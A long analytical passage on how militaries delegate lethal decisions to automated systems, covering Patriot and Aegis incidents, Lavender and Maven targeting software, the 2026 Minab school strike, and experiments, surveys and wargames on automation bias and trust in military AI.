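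The Army changed its mind and adopted automatic mode during the 1991 Gulf War because people were too slow to manage the interception of Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles. Hawley writes that the Army came home "very full of itself" and started to trust the mode more than it should have. He argued for caution in 1992, without success. The Army kept relying on automatic mode because the war seemed to have gone well, and a rival's automation had little to do with either decision.

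### Hold, tight and free

Commanders also control air-defence crews through weapons control statuses, which set out in advance what a crew may shoot at. *Machines Under Command*, an opinion article in The American Mind, defines the statuses this way and proposes using them for autonomous weapons.

| Status | What the crew may engage | An aircraft that nobody can identify |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons hold | Nothing, except in self-defence or on a specific order | Safe, unless it seems to be attacking |
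| Weapons tight | Only targets positively identified as hostile | Safe |
| Weapons free | Anything not positively identified as friendly | A permitted target |

The commander chooses a weapons control status to suit the mission and the threat, and can give different units different statuses. The biggest change is between weapons tight, which protects unidentified aircraft, and weapons free, which allows them to be shot down.

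The weapons control status determines which targets are permitted, and the weapon's operating mode determines whether a person has to act before it fires. An air-defence commander therefore delegates about as much as possible by running Patriot in automatic mode under weapons free, and very little by running the same battery in semi-automatic mode under weapons hold.

The American Mind would allow autonomous weapons to operate under weapons free or tight in the Taiwan Strait during a war, where it expects large warships and few civilians, but only under weapons hold in central Tehran. An advantage of this proposal is that a commander is responsible for choosing each status. But the statuses depend on the word "identified", so a commander who sets weapons tight for a machine needs to know what its software counts as a positive identification. The exception for self-defence causes a similar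 problem, because even weapons hold may allow the crew to fire if a computer wrongly reports that an aircraft is an incoming missile.

### The Vincennes and the Patriot shootings

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, and its captain decided to fire because he believed an Iranian fighter was attacking. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) present this as algorithm aversion. They write that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

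The Navy's own inquiry gives a slightly more complicated account. Aegis recorded the plane climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but did not label it an airliner. Crew members told the captain that it was descending towards the ship, and one operator had picked up a military code, probably from another aircraft at the airport. The crew had accurate data on their screens and misread or ignored it. Robert Work, the former deputy secretary of defense, blames cognitive overload and suggests that better automation might have prevented the shooting. He also reports in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) that about half of the civilian casualties US forces caused in Afghanistan came from misidentified targets, and that people made most of those misidentifications.

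The inquiry prompted proposals to make altitude easier to read on Aegis displays, and the Navy later funded research into how teams make decisions under stress.

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery mistakenly shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew. A British inquiry found that the system had classified the plane as a missile that homes in on radars. The operators had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence, as they had been trained to do.

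Commanders then told batteries to keep their launchers on standby. Patriot could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone made a launcher ready, which was supposed to give people a chance to check the target again. On 2 April electromagnetic interference produced a false missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired and destroyed a US Navy F-18, killing its pilot.

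Under the commanders' safeguard, the director had an order that sounded like preparation but in effect gave permission to fire. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director, which Hawley thought unfair because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. Ding (2024) argues more broadly that the way militaries developed such systems set their users up to fail.

Hawley counts 11 Patriot engagements of supposed ballistic missiles in that war, two of which (18 per cent of a tiny sample) were against friendly aircraft. After the war, a general asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended giving operators more involvement and control. Neither response involved giving up automatic mode, because people still can't intercept ballistic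 missiles manually.

These cases do not show that either people or machines are generally the weaker part. In 1991 a timing error in Patriot's software stopped a battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, from engaging a Scud that killed 28 Americans. In March 2026 Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15Es during an Iranian attack. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed this to "Kuwaiti air defenses", but TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026) reported that the Wall Street Journal's sources blamed the pilot of a single Kuwaiti fighter. TWZ could not confirm this. If the sources are right, a person made much the same mistake as the Patriot batteries did in 2003.

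### A missile that searched for its own target

Phalanx and Patriot shoot at things that come towards them, whereas the Tomahawk anti-ship missile, which the US Navy fielded in the early 1980s, went out to look for a ship. According to Work, the crew fired it along a bearing towards the enemy's estimated position. If it found nothing by the end of that flight, it flew a search pattern with its radar over the whole area the ship could have reached since launch.

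That area could be large. A missile flying at about 880 kilometres an hour takes half an hour to cover 450 kilometres, and in that time a warship travelling at 55 kilometres an hour can move about 28 kilometres in any direction. The missile might therefore have to search 2,500 square kilometres of sea, roughly the size of Luxembourg, and the crew could not call it back if it found a ferry first.

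The Navy never used the missile in combat and withdrew it in the 1990s. Distrust of its autonomy is not a documented reason for the withdrawal, although people often cite the missile as an autonomous weapon that commanders did not trust. Work's history gives no reason. Officers probably did hesitate to fire at a ship they could not see, but the Soviet fleet that the missile was built to sink had also stopped being a threat, and the Navy had a use for the same missiles against targets on land. Either of these changes could explain the withdrawal on its own.

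Work documents a searching weapon that the Pentagon turned down, the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS). The military developed this small flying munition after the 1991 Gulf War to hunt mobile missile launchers. It could fly 70 miles, search an area of 62 square miles and attack anything that matched its library of targets. It passed its tests, but Pentagon leaders never fielded it because they worried about hitting the wrong thing, especially in longer searches over bigger areas. A data link would have let a person check each target, but it would have cost more and given the enemy something to jam.

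The Navy was more comfortable with CAPTOR, a mine it fielded in 1979. CAPTOR sat on the deep ocean floor, listened for Soviet submarines and released a torpedo at them without human approval. It ignored surface ships, there are no civilian submarines at that depth, and friendly submarine crews knew where the mines were. CAPTOR was at least as autonomous as LOCAAS, so leaders seem to have treated the two differently because of what else each weapon might hit.

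### Jamming and the last few hundred metres in Ukraine

Pilots have steered most small attack drones in Ukraine by radio while watching live video from the drone. Jammers drown out the radio signal. The link is usually worst at the end of the flight, when the drone is far from its pilot, close to the enemy's jammers, and so low that hills and buildings block the signal. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour that loses contact 500 metres from a tank has to fly the last 18 seconds without its pilot.

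Developers on both sides have responded by putting a small computer on the drone. The pilot marks the tank on the video, the software locks on to it, and the drone steers itself the rest of the way. The pilot still chooses the target, so the drone would count as semi-autonomous under US policy. But if the software switches to an ambulance driving past, or the tank's crew climbs out to surrender, a pilot without a link to the drone cannot stop the attack.

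Both armies also fly drones that unspool a fibre-optic cable behind them. Jamming cannot affect the signal in the cable, so the pilot keeps control until impact, though the spool is heavy and the cable can snag or break. The popularity of these drones suggests that commanders mainly want a drone that reaches its target and are happy to leave a person in control when the technology allows it. This supports the view that they delegate only as much as they need to. However, each drone still needs its own pilot, so an army that wants to send hundreds at once has a reason to prefer software.

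Russia's V2U drone reportedly picks its own targets. In November 2026, AFP's *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?* reported that such weapons were not yet widely used, although analysts had noted that Russia had deployed them in Ukraine and the United States in Iran.

Ukrainian commanders also use software to decide where to send their weapons. Kahn and colleagues list three programs, Delta, GisArta and Kropyva, that combine reports from battlefield sensors and recommend actions. Officers still choose missions and areas, and in most drone attacks a pilot picks the individual target, though commanders have given up control of the last stretch of the flight.

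### How long Israeli officers looked at Lavender's targets

In Gaza, the main argument has been about software that recommends people to kill. The Israeli program Lavender rated how likely someone was to belong to Hamas or Islamic Jihad. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, who had interviewed six intelligence officers, reported that it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians early in the war. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to check that it was a man.

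At that speed, one officer could have approved all 37,000 in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days. The officers also said the army authorised general use of the list after checking several hundred names and finding about 90 per cent were right. If the same error rate applied to the whole list, Lavender would have wrongly marked about 3,700 people.

The Israeli military disputes this. It describes Lavender as a database that helps analysts cross-check intelligence, not as a list of people to attack, and says analysts must verify each target independently. Relying on a Washington Post investigation from December 2024, Kahn and colleagues also conclude that the reports of approvals within seconds were "likely incorrect". They think Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had decided to accept.

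No public record shows how long officers spent on each target, so outsiders can't settle the dispute. Both explanations could also be true, since commanders may have chosen a low threshold and officers may then have spent little time on the names that passed it. If Kahn and colleagues are right, the machine had less influence than Abraham's report suggested, but officers still may not have reviewed each person on the list carefully.

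Choosing the threshold may have been the more important decision. Suppose that software gives each person a score from 0 to 100. Lowering the threshold from 90 to 80 could add thousands of names, many of them identified with less certainty. A commander who sets the threshold has a lot of control over how many people the army will attack, without knowing anything about most of them.

### What Maven speeds up

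The American equivalent for choosing targets is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir built for the Pentagon. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how it shortens several steps:

1. It brings satellite pictures, drone video, radar and other intelligence into one map. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, was already feeding it from 179 sources in 2024.
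2. Image-recognition software marks possible targets, which an analyst can accept or reject.
3. The system suggests which aircraft or missile to use, taking account of distance, fuel and time.
4. The user can order the strike in the same program and then watch the results.

Before Maven, staff copied information between eight or nine separate systems. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded the project, said that people used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. Much of the gain therefore comes from ending clerical work, which can be automated without reducing human judgment. Maven also uses large language models, including Anthropic's Claude, to search and summarise documents. Claude was one component of Maven, and Defense One (2026) corrected early accounts that treated it as the targeting system itself.

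The best-known figure that journalists and officials have quoted for Maven's speed is that 20 people can now do the work of 2,000. It comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), which studied how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. The corps matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's best targeting cell with about 20 people in place of more than 2,000. The exercises ended with live fire, but the practice targets did not hide or shoot back. Probasco relied heavily on interviews with people who had built or used the system and did not publish the measure of performance.

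The figure has changed as others repeated it. Kahn and colleagues cite Probasco for a hundredfold cut in the time needed to target accurately, but the hundredfold cut was in the number of staff. Probasco also mentions 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, a rate Army leaders hoped to achieve.

Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, relays a Washington Post claim that Maven's capacity rose from fewer than 100 targets a day to 5,000. It also relays a claim by Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, that one person had done in two weeks what took 50 to 100 analysts six months in 2003. That would cut labour by a factor of 650 to 1,300, far more than in the Army exercises, but Sankar's company sells the product.

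| Figure | Where it comes from | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 20 people in place of 2,000 | Army exercises, in Probasco | Staff in a targeting cell |
| 1,000 decisions an hour | Army leaders' hopes, in Probasco | A goal |
| 5,000 targets a day | Washington Post, in Rudaw | Targets processed, not struck |
| One person for two weeks | A Palantir executive, in Rudaw | Preparing 1,000 targets |
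| More than 1,000 targets in 24 hours | US Central Command | Targets struck on the first day of the Iran war |

The strikes themselves are better documented. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026), written by a serving Air Force officer, reports that US forces hit more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. That averages about 340 a day, within the range of 300 to 500 that Al-Monitor (2026) reported for the period after the first three weeks.

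It is less clear how much of this was due to Maven. CSIS calls the first day's total ten times what was possible before the system existed. But *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations* (Manson, 2026) reports that the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, described the opening assault as nearly double the scale of the 2003 assault on Iraq. The number of strikes also depends on how many aircraft and missiles a force has, and on how many targets are worth hitting. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that by July Cooper had told Washington the list of targets had mostly run out. Iran was still fighting in November.

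### Who approves a strike on Iran

In DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026), Cooper promised that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" and said AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. His spokesman, Captain Timothy Hawkins, told Manson that the tools do not make targeting decisions and that commanders take part in a rigorous legal process for selecting targets.

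Reporters have described a larger role for the software, though their accounts do not strictly contradict this. According to Washington Post sources quoted in Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*, Maven suggested hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Air Force Times reports that Maven also drafted a legal justification for each strike. A person who approves such a target still makes the final decision, but has much less to do with the earlier ones.

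Probasco describes a workflow that sends each request up the chain of command for approval, but the military has not published which ranks approved strikes on Iran, how many people reviewed each target or how long they took. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment to Al-Monitor on how Maven had performed.

A force can strike quickly and still review targets thoroughly if it employs enough reviewers, so the tempo alone is not enough to judge how carefully people looked. If one officer had approved all 1,000 targets on the first day, each would have received about 86 seconds. Twenty officers sharing the work around the clock could have spent nearly half an hour on each. For anyone worried about human control, the cut in staff is more alarming than the gain in speed, because an army that takes the chance to go from 2,000 people to 20 has removed most of those who might have noticed a mistake.

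Political leaders have also been passing authority down to officers. CBS News describes an earlier procedure in which seven decision-makers, including the president, had to approve a counter-terrorism strike, and any one of them could stop it. In 2025 the Trump administration let senior officers strike targets with an official terrorist designation without asking the White House, partly because commanders complained that approvals were too slow, according to Air Force Times' *Trump administration eases restrictions on military airstrikes* (2025). That change preceded the war with Iran and gave authority to people rather than machines, but it moved more decisions to the level of command that uses Maven.

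### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, an American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Reported death tolls range from 156 to 175, and most of the dead were children. The building had once been part of a neighbouring Revolutionary Guards base. As of late November, the Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation.

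*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) attributes the strike to human error, although many critics immediately blamed AI. Former military officials and people familiar with the campaign said the base was probably on a list of targets that analysts had built up over many years. Human reviewers would have checked the target again 24 to 48 hours before the strike, but they would have had little reason to doubt it unless they compared old and new satellite pictures. The newer pictures showed added walls and a separate entrance, and even an Iranian business directory listed the school.

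Other reports broadly agree that old information was the cause. Human Rights Watch (2026) cites a New York Times report that Central Command officers had set the coordinates using outdated data. In July, The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relayed CNN's finding that officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times report that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but the note never reached the people choosing targets because their systems were not connected. These accounts rest mostly on unnamed sources. O'Connor notes that some reports also mention over-reliance on AI.

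RUSI's *The Hour That Worked*, a guest commentary by Burak Oktenli, nevertheless treats Minab as a failure of command at machine speed. It contrasts the 2026 campaign with the American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, for which planners matched each weapon to its target well in advance. Oktenli argues that cutting the process to seconds removed the point at which someone would have checked the data.

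This is a good argument for setting a point at which somebody must confirm that information is current, but Minab doesn't illustrate it well. If Albergotti's sources are right, people had also chosen the base as a target in advance and had a day or two for a final review, which gave them time to find the school they missed. Speed more plausibly mattered because of the number of targets, since reviewers who had to check hundreds before the first day would have had less attention for each.

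Larry Lewis, who advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often come from assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI can make this kind of error faster if it only copies what the military already does. He thinks checking the results afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine decides. Little evidence on results is available. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined early American use of AI targeting in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced harm to civilians.

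Witnesses told Congress at a September hearing that human approval may not be enough to guarantee control over decisions that rely on AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Minab strike supports their point even if AI had no part in it, because people approved that target too.

### Where delegation has gone furthest

Commanders have given machines the most freedom to fire when defending against missiles. The break-even model favours automation there, and missiles look unlike most other things in the sky. CAPTOR shows that attack weapons can get similar freedom where there are no civilians. Ray Ramos, a former US Army Ranger who once authorised fire that wounded two of his own men, takes a similar view in *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026). He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude and on the open ocean,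 but not in close combat on the ground.

Leaders also delegate where it is less safe. Jamming has led them to use self-guiding drones in trenches and villages, where identifying a target is much harder. They need these drones when a radio link breaks, which is as likely in a crowded place as in an empty one.

Targeting software has spread even more widely, including into cities, where commanders would be least willing to let a weapon choose its own targets. Leaders can adopt it without feeling that they have given up control, because someone still approves each strike. The Pentagon rejected LOCAAS because it might attack the wrong target within a 62-square-mile area. Maven helps select targets across a country of more than 600,000 square miles, which the Pentagon considers acceptable because a human reviews them, though it has not disclosed the length or quality of that review.

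## Surveys and experiments with officers, cadets and the public

Human approval of a machine's recommendations protects people only if the reviewers notice when the machine is wrong. Outsiders can rarely check this in a real campaign, where often nobody knows the right answer. In an experiment, researchers know the right answer and can deliberately give participants bad advice to see whether they notice.

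### Friendly or enemy aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, did this with 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. Each participant went through the same steps:

1. They learned to tell their own military's aircraft from an adversary's by the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. They practised on five pictures with no time limit and found out each time whether they were right.
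2. They then judged ten more pictures, with ten or seven seconds for each. The first five hid the features only partly, so a careful participant could still work out the answer. The other five were harder.
3. After most answers, a "team member" offered advice. This was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and the researchers described it either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing. They made the advice right or wrong at random.
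4. The participant kept the first answer or switched.

People with a little background in AI relied on it most. The researchers scored each participant's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it. They estimated that the chance of switching answers after AI advice was 20 per cent at the lowest scores, rose to a peak of 25 per cent and fell to 16 per cent at the highest. They compared this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they understand. These figures count switches to right answers as well as wrong ones, so the lower reliance among people with the most background is an improvement only if they were ignoring bad advice more often than good.

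Participants switched most often when the adviser was a well-tested human analyst. If the adviser was still in testing, they were more likely to follow an AI than a person. They also switched more in the harder rounds.

Most participants did poorly at the task. On average, they got 2.65 of the five practice pictures right, compared with the 2.5 expected from guessing. People who are guessing have little reason to stick with an answer, so some participants who seemed to defer to a machine may not have minded which answer they gave.

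### How West Point cadets handled wrong advice

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment at the United States Military Academy at West Point, which trains army officers. They invited 529 cadets on a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed it for a tiny amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with the 702 participants in the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

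The experiment measured two errors in the easier rounds with an AI adviser, because participants could check those answers themselves. Switching to a wrong answer on the AI's advice counted as automation bias, and not following its correct advice counted as algorithm aversion.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice pictures identified correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Automation bias, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
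| Automation bias, as a share of rounds where that advice was wrong (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Algorithm aversion, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% (229 of 516) | 45.1% (718 of 1,592) |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. After adjustment for age, sex, practice score, background in AI and attitudes to it, the 95 per cent confidence intervals for the cadets (4.4 to 12.1 per cent) and the public (15.0 to 21.3 per cent) do not overlap.

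The cadets' advantage may be larger than these figures suggest, because wrong advice can mislead only someone who started with the right answer, and the cadets probably did so more often. If each group was as accurate in the easier rounds as in practice, the cadets would start with 77 right answers in 100 rounds with wrong advice and give up about 8 of them, or about one in ten. The public would start with 52 and give up about 18, or about one in three.

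On the same assumption, the cadets would finish those 100 rounds with about 31 wrong answers, and 23 of those would be mistakes they had made before seeing any advice, so deference to the AI was not their main problem. A human check can fail because the human can't tell a friendly aircraft from an enemy one, even if they are willing to overrule the machine.

The figures for algorithm aversion are much harder to trust. Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to accept wrong advice, and that whatever protected the cadets from automation bias did not make them better at taking good advice. But they seem to have counted every easier round with AI advice, including those in which the participant was already right and the AI agreed. With 702 people, five easier rounds each and AI advice in about four rounds out of nine, roughly 1,560 easier rounds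 should have included AI advice, and the study has 1,592. A participant who correctly answers "enemy", sees that the AI agrees and keeps the answer has not rejected any advice. The researchers acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in a first answer, but including rounds where the AI agreed looks like a more serious problem. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about algorithm aversion, though it is useful evidence about automation bias.

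### Whether training made the difference

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's teaching helps to explain the cadets' results, but say they cannot prove it. All cadets learn about military technology and receive some instruction in using AI. About 14 per cent of them answered both questions in a short AI quiz correctly, compared with fewer than 0.3 per cent of the original 9,000 adults. The cadets were more excited about AI than the young people in the comparison group, but also more worried about its dangers. On balance they disagreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while the comparison group agreed.

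The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was well tested, and it made little difference whether the adviser was a person or an AI. The comparison group hardly distinguished between a tested adviser and an untested one.

A participant's background in AI did not predict whether they followed wrong advice after the researchers controlled for which group the person was in. It probably would have if lessons about AI were the main protection against wrong advice. The groups also differed in nationality and sex, as the cadets were all American and 72 per cent male, while the comparison group came from nine countries and was 43 per cent male. The cadets took part three years later, when chatbots were far more familiar. They may also have tried harder, since they expect to do this kind of work and their course director had invited them.

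People may defer to machines more at work than they did in this experiment. Participants committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, whereas an analyst using software like Maven may see its suggestion first, and the Patriot crews of 2003 could already see the computer's classification. The experimental AI was also wrong about half the time. Earlier research cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people wrongly defer more often to a consistently accurate system, because they stop checking it. An accurate targeting system could therefore produce more automation bias than the inaccurate AI in the experiment.

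The design also left out errors of omission, such as missing an attack because the computer gave no alarm. It tested individuals, although an army's standard procedures can cause over-reliance too. If they require officers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, even an officer who judges its accuracy correctly may follow it.

### What officers say they would trust

Surveys of military personnel measure which machines they would be willing to work with, not how they treat a particular piece of advice. In an early study of this kind, published in 2019, the political scientists Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider asked American troops who direct air strikes from the ground about crewed and uncrewed aircraft. Their main finding, as summarised in Modern War Institute's *Trust but verify*, was that these troops trusted crewed aircraft more when soldiers on the ground were under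 fire. Drone operators disputed the findings.

This study is now mostly of historical interest. American drones then had remote human pilots, so the troops were choosing where the pilot would sit, with a person in control either way. Soldiers in Ukraine have since come to depend on drones every day. But the study shows that people can distrust a weapon for reasons unrelated to who makes the decisions, and that their distrust may fade with experience.

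Paul Lushenko, an army officer who teaches at the US Army War College, surveyed officers there and at the Naval War College in October 2023. The American military draws its generals and admirals from such officers, so this is one of the few studies of people close to senior command. Nearly 100 gave usable answers, but they were volunteers at two colleges and do not represent the whole military.

In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) had each officer read nine versions of a scenario in which the US Army adopts a new AI technology in a large war against a peer adversary. He randomly varied nine features, including the technology's purpose, accuracy and autonomy, the number of civilian casualties, and who regulated the technology. The officers rated their trust in each version from 1 to 5, and he converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

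Civilian casualties affected the officers' trust most. The highest level of casualties lowered trust by 0.31 compared with a version that caused at most two. Moving from moderate to maximum precision raised trust by 0.11. Compared with no regulation, international regulation raised it by 0.09, and American regulation by almost as much. The officers also preferred AI that gathered intelligence or protected troops to AI that carried out strikes.

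They trusted systems that shared control between human and machine more than fully autonomous or manually operated ones. Their ratings averaged 0.68 for shared control and 0.59 for full autonomy. They were especially wary of full autonomy in a weapon that carried out strikes. One officer wrote that AI "should not have the final GO/NOGO decision".

On average, the officers were less hostile than that remark suggests. Even the fully autonomous systems scored above 0.5, the middle of the scale. Officers like these might well accept an autonomous weapon that was accurate and killed few civilians, which are roughly the qualities a manufacturer would promise.

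Whether China or Russia had adopted the same technology made no clear difference to the officers' trust. This is weak evidence against the theory that competition drives automation, since Lushenko asked only about trust, and an officer can distrust a weapon but still want it because the enemy has one.

It is also unclear which level of war the answers apply to. The 2026 article presents them as evidence about strategic decisions, but the scenario describes a technology that an army uses to carry out strikes, collect intelligence or relay communications. Lushenko's earlier article for the Modern War Institute said the same survey was about working with machines on the battlefield. He argues that senior officers probably weigh similar things at every level, and cites a study by Miron and colleagues that found much the same among senior British officers. But he also cites research, including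 his own with the philosopher Robert Sparrow, which found that military personnel distinguish between AI on the battlefield and AI in the war room. His survey is therefore better evidence about weapons than about advice to a president.

In November 2023 he gave the survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains future officers at American universities. They trusted the technology more than the senior officers did and were more willing to accept less accurate systems, particularly if those systems contributed a lot to the mission.

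This need not conflict with the caution of the West Point cadets, who were also enthusiastic about AI in general. Someone can be keen on a technology and still check its answers, so young officers' stated trust in AI may be a poor guide to how carefully they would review its output.

### What the public accepts

Elected leaders also have to consider voters. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, the polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people in early 2026, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). Three of the uses involved lethal force and three did not, and in each set, the AI's control increased from one use to the next. The average ratings for four of the countries follow.

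| Use of AI | Britain | United States | Germany | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find supply routes in satellite images | 5.08 | 5.22 | 5.33 | 5.40 |
| Recommend safe evacuation routes | 4.94 | 5.15 | 5.10 | 5.33 |
| Control drones that disrupt enemy communications | 4.71 | 4.99 | 4.91 | 5.36 |
| Identify possible targets for air strikes | 4.67 | 4.85 | 4.92 | 5.38 |
| Suggest attack options during combat | 4.45 | 4.83 | 4.80 | 5.28 |
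| Detect and destroy enemy units without human intervention | 3.89 | 4.31 | 4.15 | 5.06 |

In all nine countries, people preferred non-lethal uses to lethal ones and liked the fully autonomous weapon least. Britain was the only country where that weapon's average rating fell below 4, the middle of the scale. The gap between lethal and non-lethal uses was smaller in China and Taiwan, where support was higher overall. Differences between countries accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation in people's overall support.

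The question presented the autonomous weapon favourably. It described a defence system that destroys "enemy units on the battlefield", without mentioning civilians or the risk that the machine misidentifies the enemy. Support would probably be lower for a weapon that targets people in a city.

People also held firmer principles than their ratings suggest. Americans averaged 6.05 out of 7 in agreement that machines should never be allowed to make life-and-death decisions without human control, yet they gave 4.31 to a system that would make exactly those decisions. Campaigners and arms manufacturers could therefore each quote an accurate figure from the survey to support their position.

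The best predictor of support was how much good a person expected AI to do for society, followed by willingness to use military force. Moral opposition to lethal autonomy predicted lower support for the fully autonomous weapon but was almost unrelated to support across the six uses as a whole. People who worried more about AI's risks were slightly more supportive of military AI, which the researchers had not expected. One explanation they offer is that people who think a technology is powerful and dangerous may not want their own country to go without it.

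The researchers expect public opinion to place "selective rather than general" constraints on governments. Leaders might face real opposition if they announced a weapon that kills without human approval, but probably not if they bought software to pick targets for air strikes, which even British respondents rated above the middle of the scale. Public opinion therefore does little to limit targeting software, the kind of delegation that has spread furthest.

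Those attitudes may have changed since the survey ended on 2 March 2026. The war with Iran had begun only two days earlier, so few respondents could have known about the strike on the school in Minab or the reports of AI's role in the campaign.

Other research suggests that public opinion depends on circumstances. Lushenko cites work by Horowitz in which support for autonomous weapons rose when other countries had them or when the weapons protected soldiers. He also cites a study by Rosendorf and colleagues in which the risk of hitting the wrong target reduced Americans' approval the most. A government could perhaps win support by pointing to a rival's autonomous weapons, then lose it after an accident. None of these surveys shows that a leader has changed a decision about military AI because of public opinion.

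### What cadets can tell us about heads of government

The West Point experiment provides almost no evidence about whether a president would let a machine decide to use force. The cadets made the final decision in every round and could not delegate it, and the researchers measured only how they used advice. A head of government, by contrast, decides whether to have an automated system at all. Reiter expects leaders to refuse mainly because they want a way out of a war they may regret, a concern that did not arise in a task about wing shapes.

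The experiment also involved a different kind of decision from those a president faces. Each aircraft was either friendly or hostile, and participants could check which in the easier rounds. A president deciding whether to retaliate against a border attack has no known correct answer to check against. The president also has advisers, possibly hours or days to think, and a political career at stake.

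Horowitz and Kahn justify testing ordinary adults partly by arguing that low-level personnel would identify aircraft, "rather than elites working in the White House". Kahn and colleagues defend using cadets because the army chooses many of its senior leaders from among West Point graduates. But a 22-year-old cadet needs decades of promotions to become a general, and that experience may change how they treat advice. Only two West Point graduates, Ulysses Grant and Dwight Eisenhower, have become president.

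The experiment is more informative about the people who prepare information for a leader. A president who insists on personally authorising any nuclear strike still depends on watch officers to recognise a false alarm, as Petrov did. If officers resemble the cadets, they would resist most bad advice when they can check it themselves. This is weak evidence of how they would treat a missile warning, which they often can't check in the time available.

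Schwartz and Horowitz surveyed British members of parliament, who are closer to heads of government than cadets are. But neither their survey nor the studies above asked serving heads of government what they would delegate. Their answers might not help much, because almost any leader would tell a researcher that a human will always decide.

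## Wargames in which players could delegate

Wargames let researchers see what people would delegate without asking them directly. Players take roles such as president or defence minister in a fictional crisis, argue about what to do and commit to a plan. A 2026 essay in War on the Rocks argues that much of a game's value comes from showing how and why players make their decisions, because they bring professional habits and beliefs that may never come up in an interview.

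Games can't show how often real leaders would make the same choices. If a fifth of the teams in a game automated their missiles, that would not mean a fifth of governments would, because designers pick the crisis and players know that nobody will die. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, also warn that games push players towards action more than reality does.

### A nuclear force that might not receive its orders

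The largest of these games is about cyber attacks on nuclear command systems, the networks that carry warnings to leaders and orders to their forces. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran it with 580 players in 115 teams between 2018 and 2020, and reported the results in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023). More than half the players had at least 15 years of professional experience, but 18 per cent were students or beginners, and only 16 per cent described themselves as nuclear experts.

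Each team of four to six acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country called Our State. In the first crisis, its equally strong neighbour, Other State, seized a disputed region. In the second, Other State invaded and was considering a nuclear first strike. The researchers randomly chose which teams had a cyber weapon that would probably stop Other State from launching its nuclear weapons for a while, and which teams learned that Other State had the same kind of weapon against them.

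| What the team had | Teams in first / second crisis | Nuclear alert in first crisis | Nuclear attack in second crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cyber weapon and a vulnerability | 30 / 26 | 38% | 11% |
| A cyber weapon only | 27 / 24 | 41% | 21% |
| A vulnerability only | 30 / 23 | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28 / 24 | 28% | 0% |

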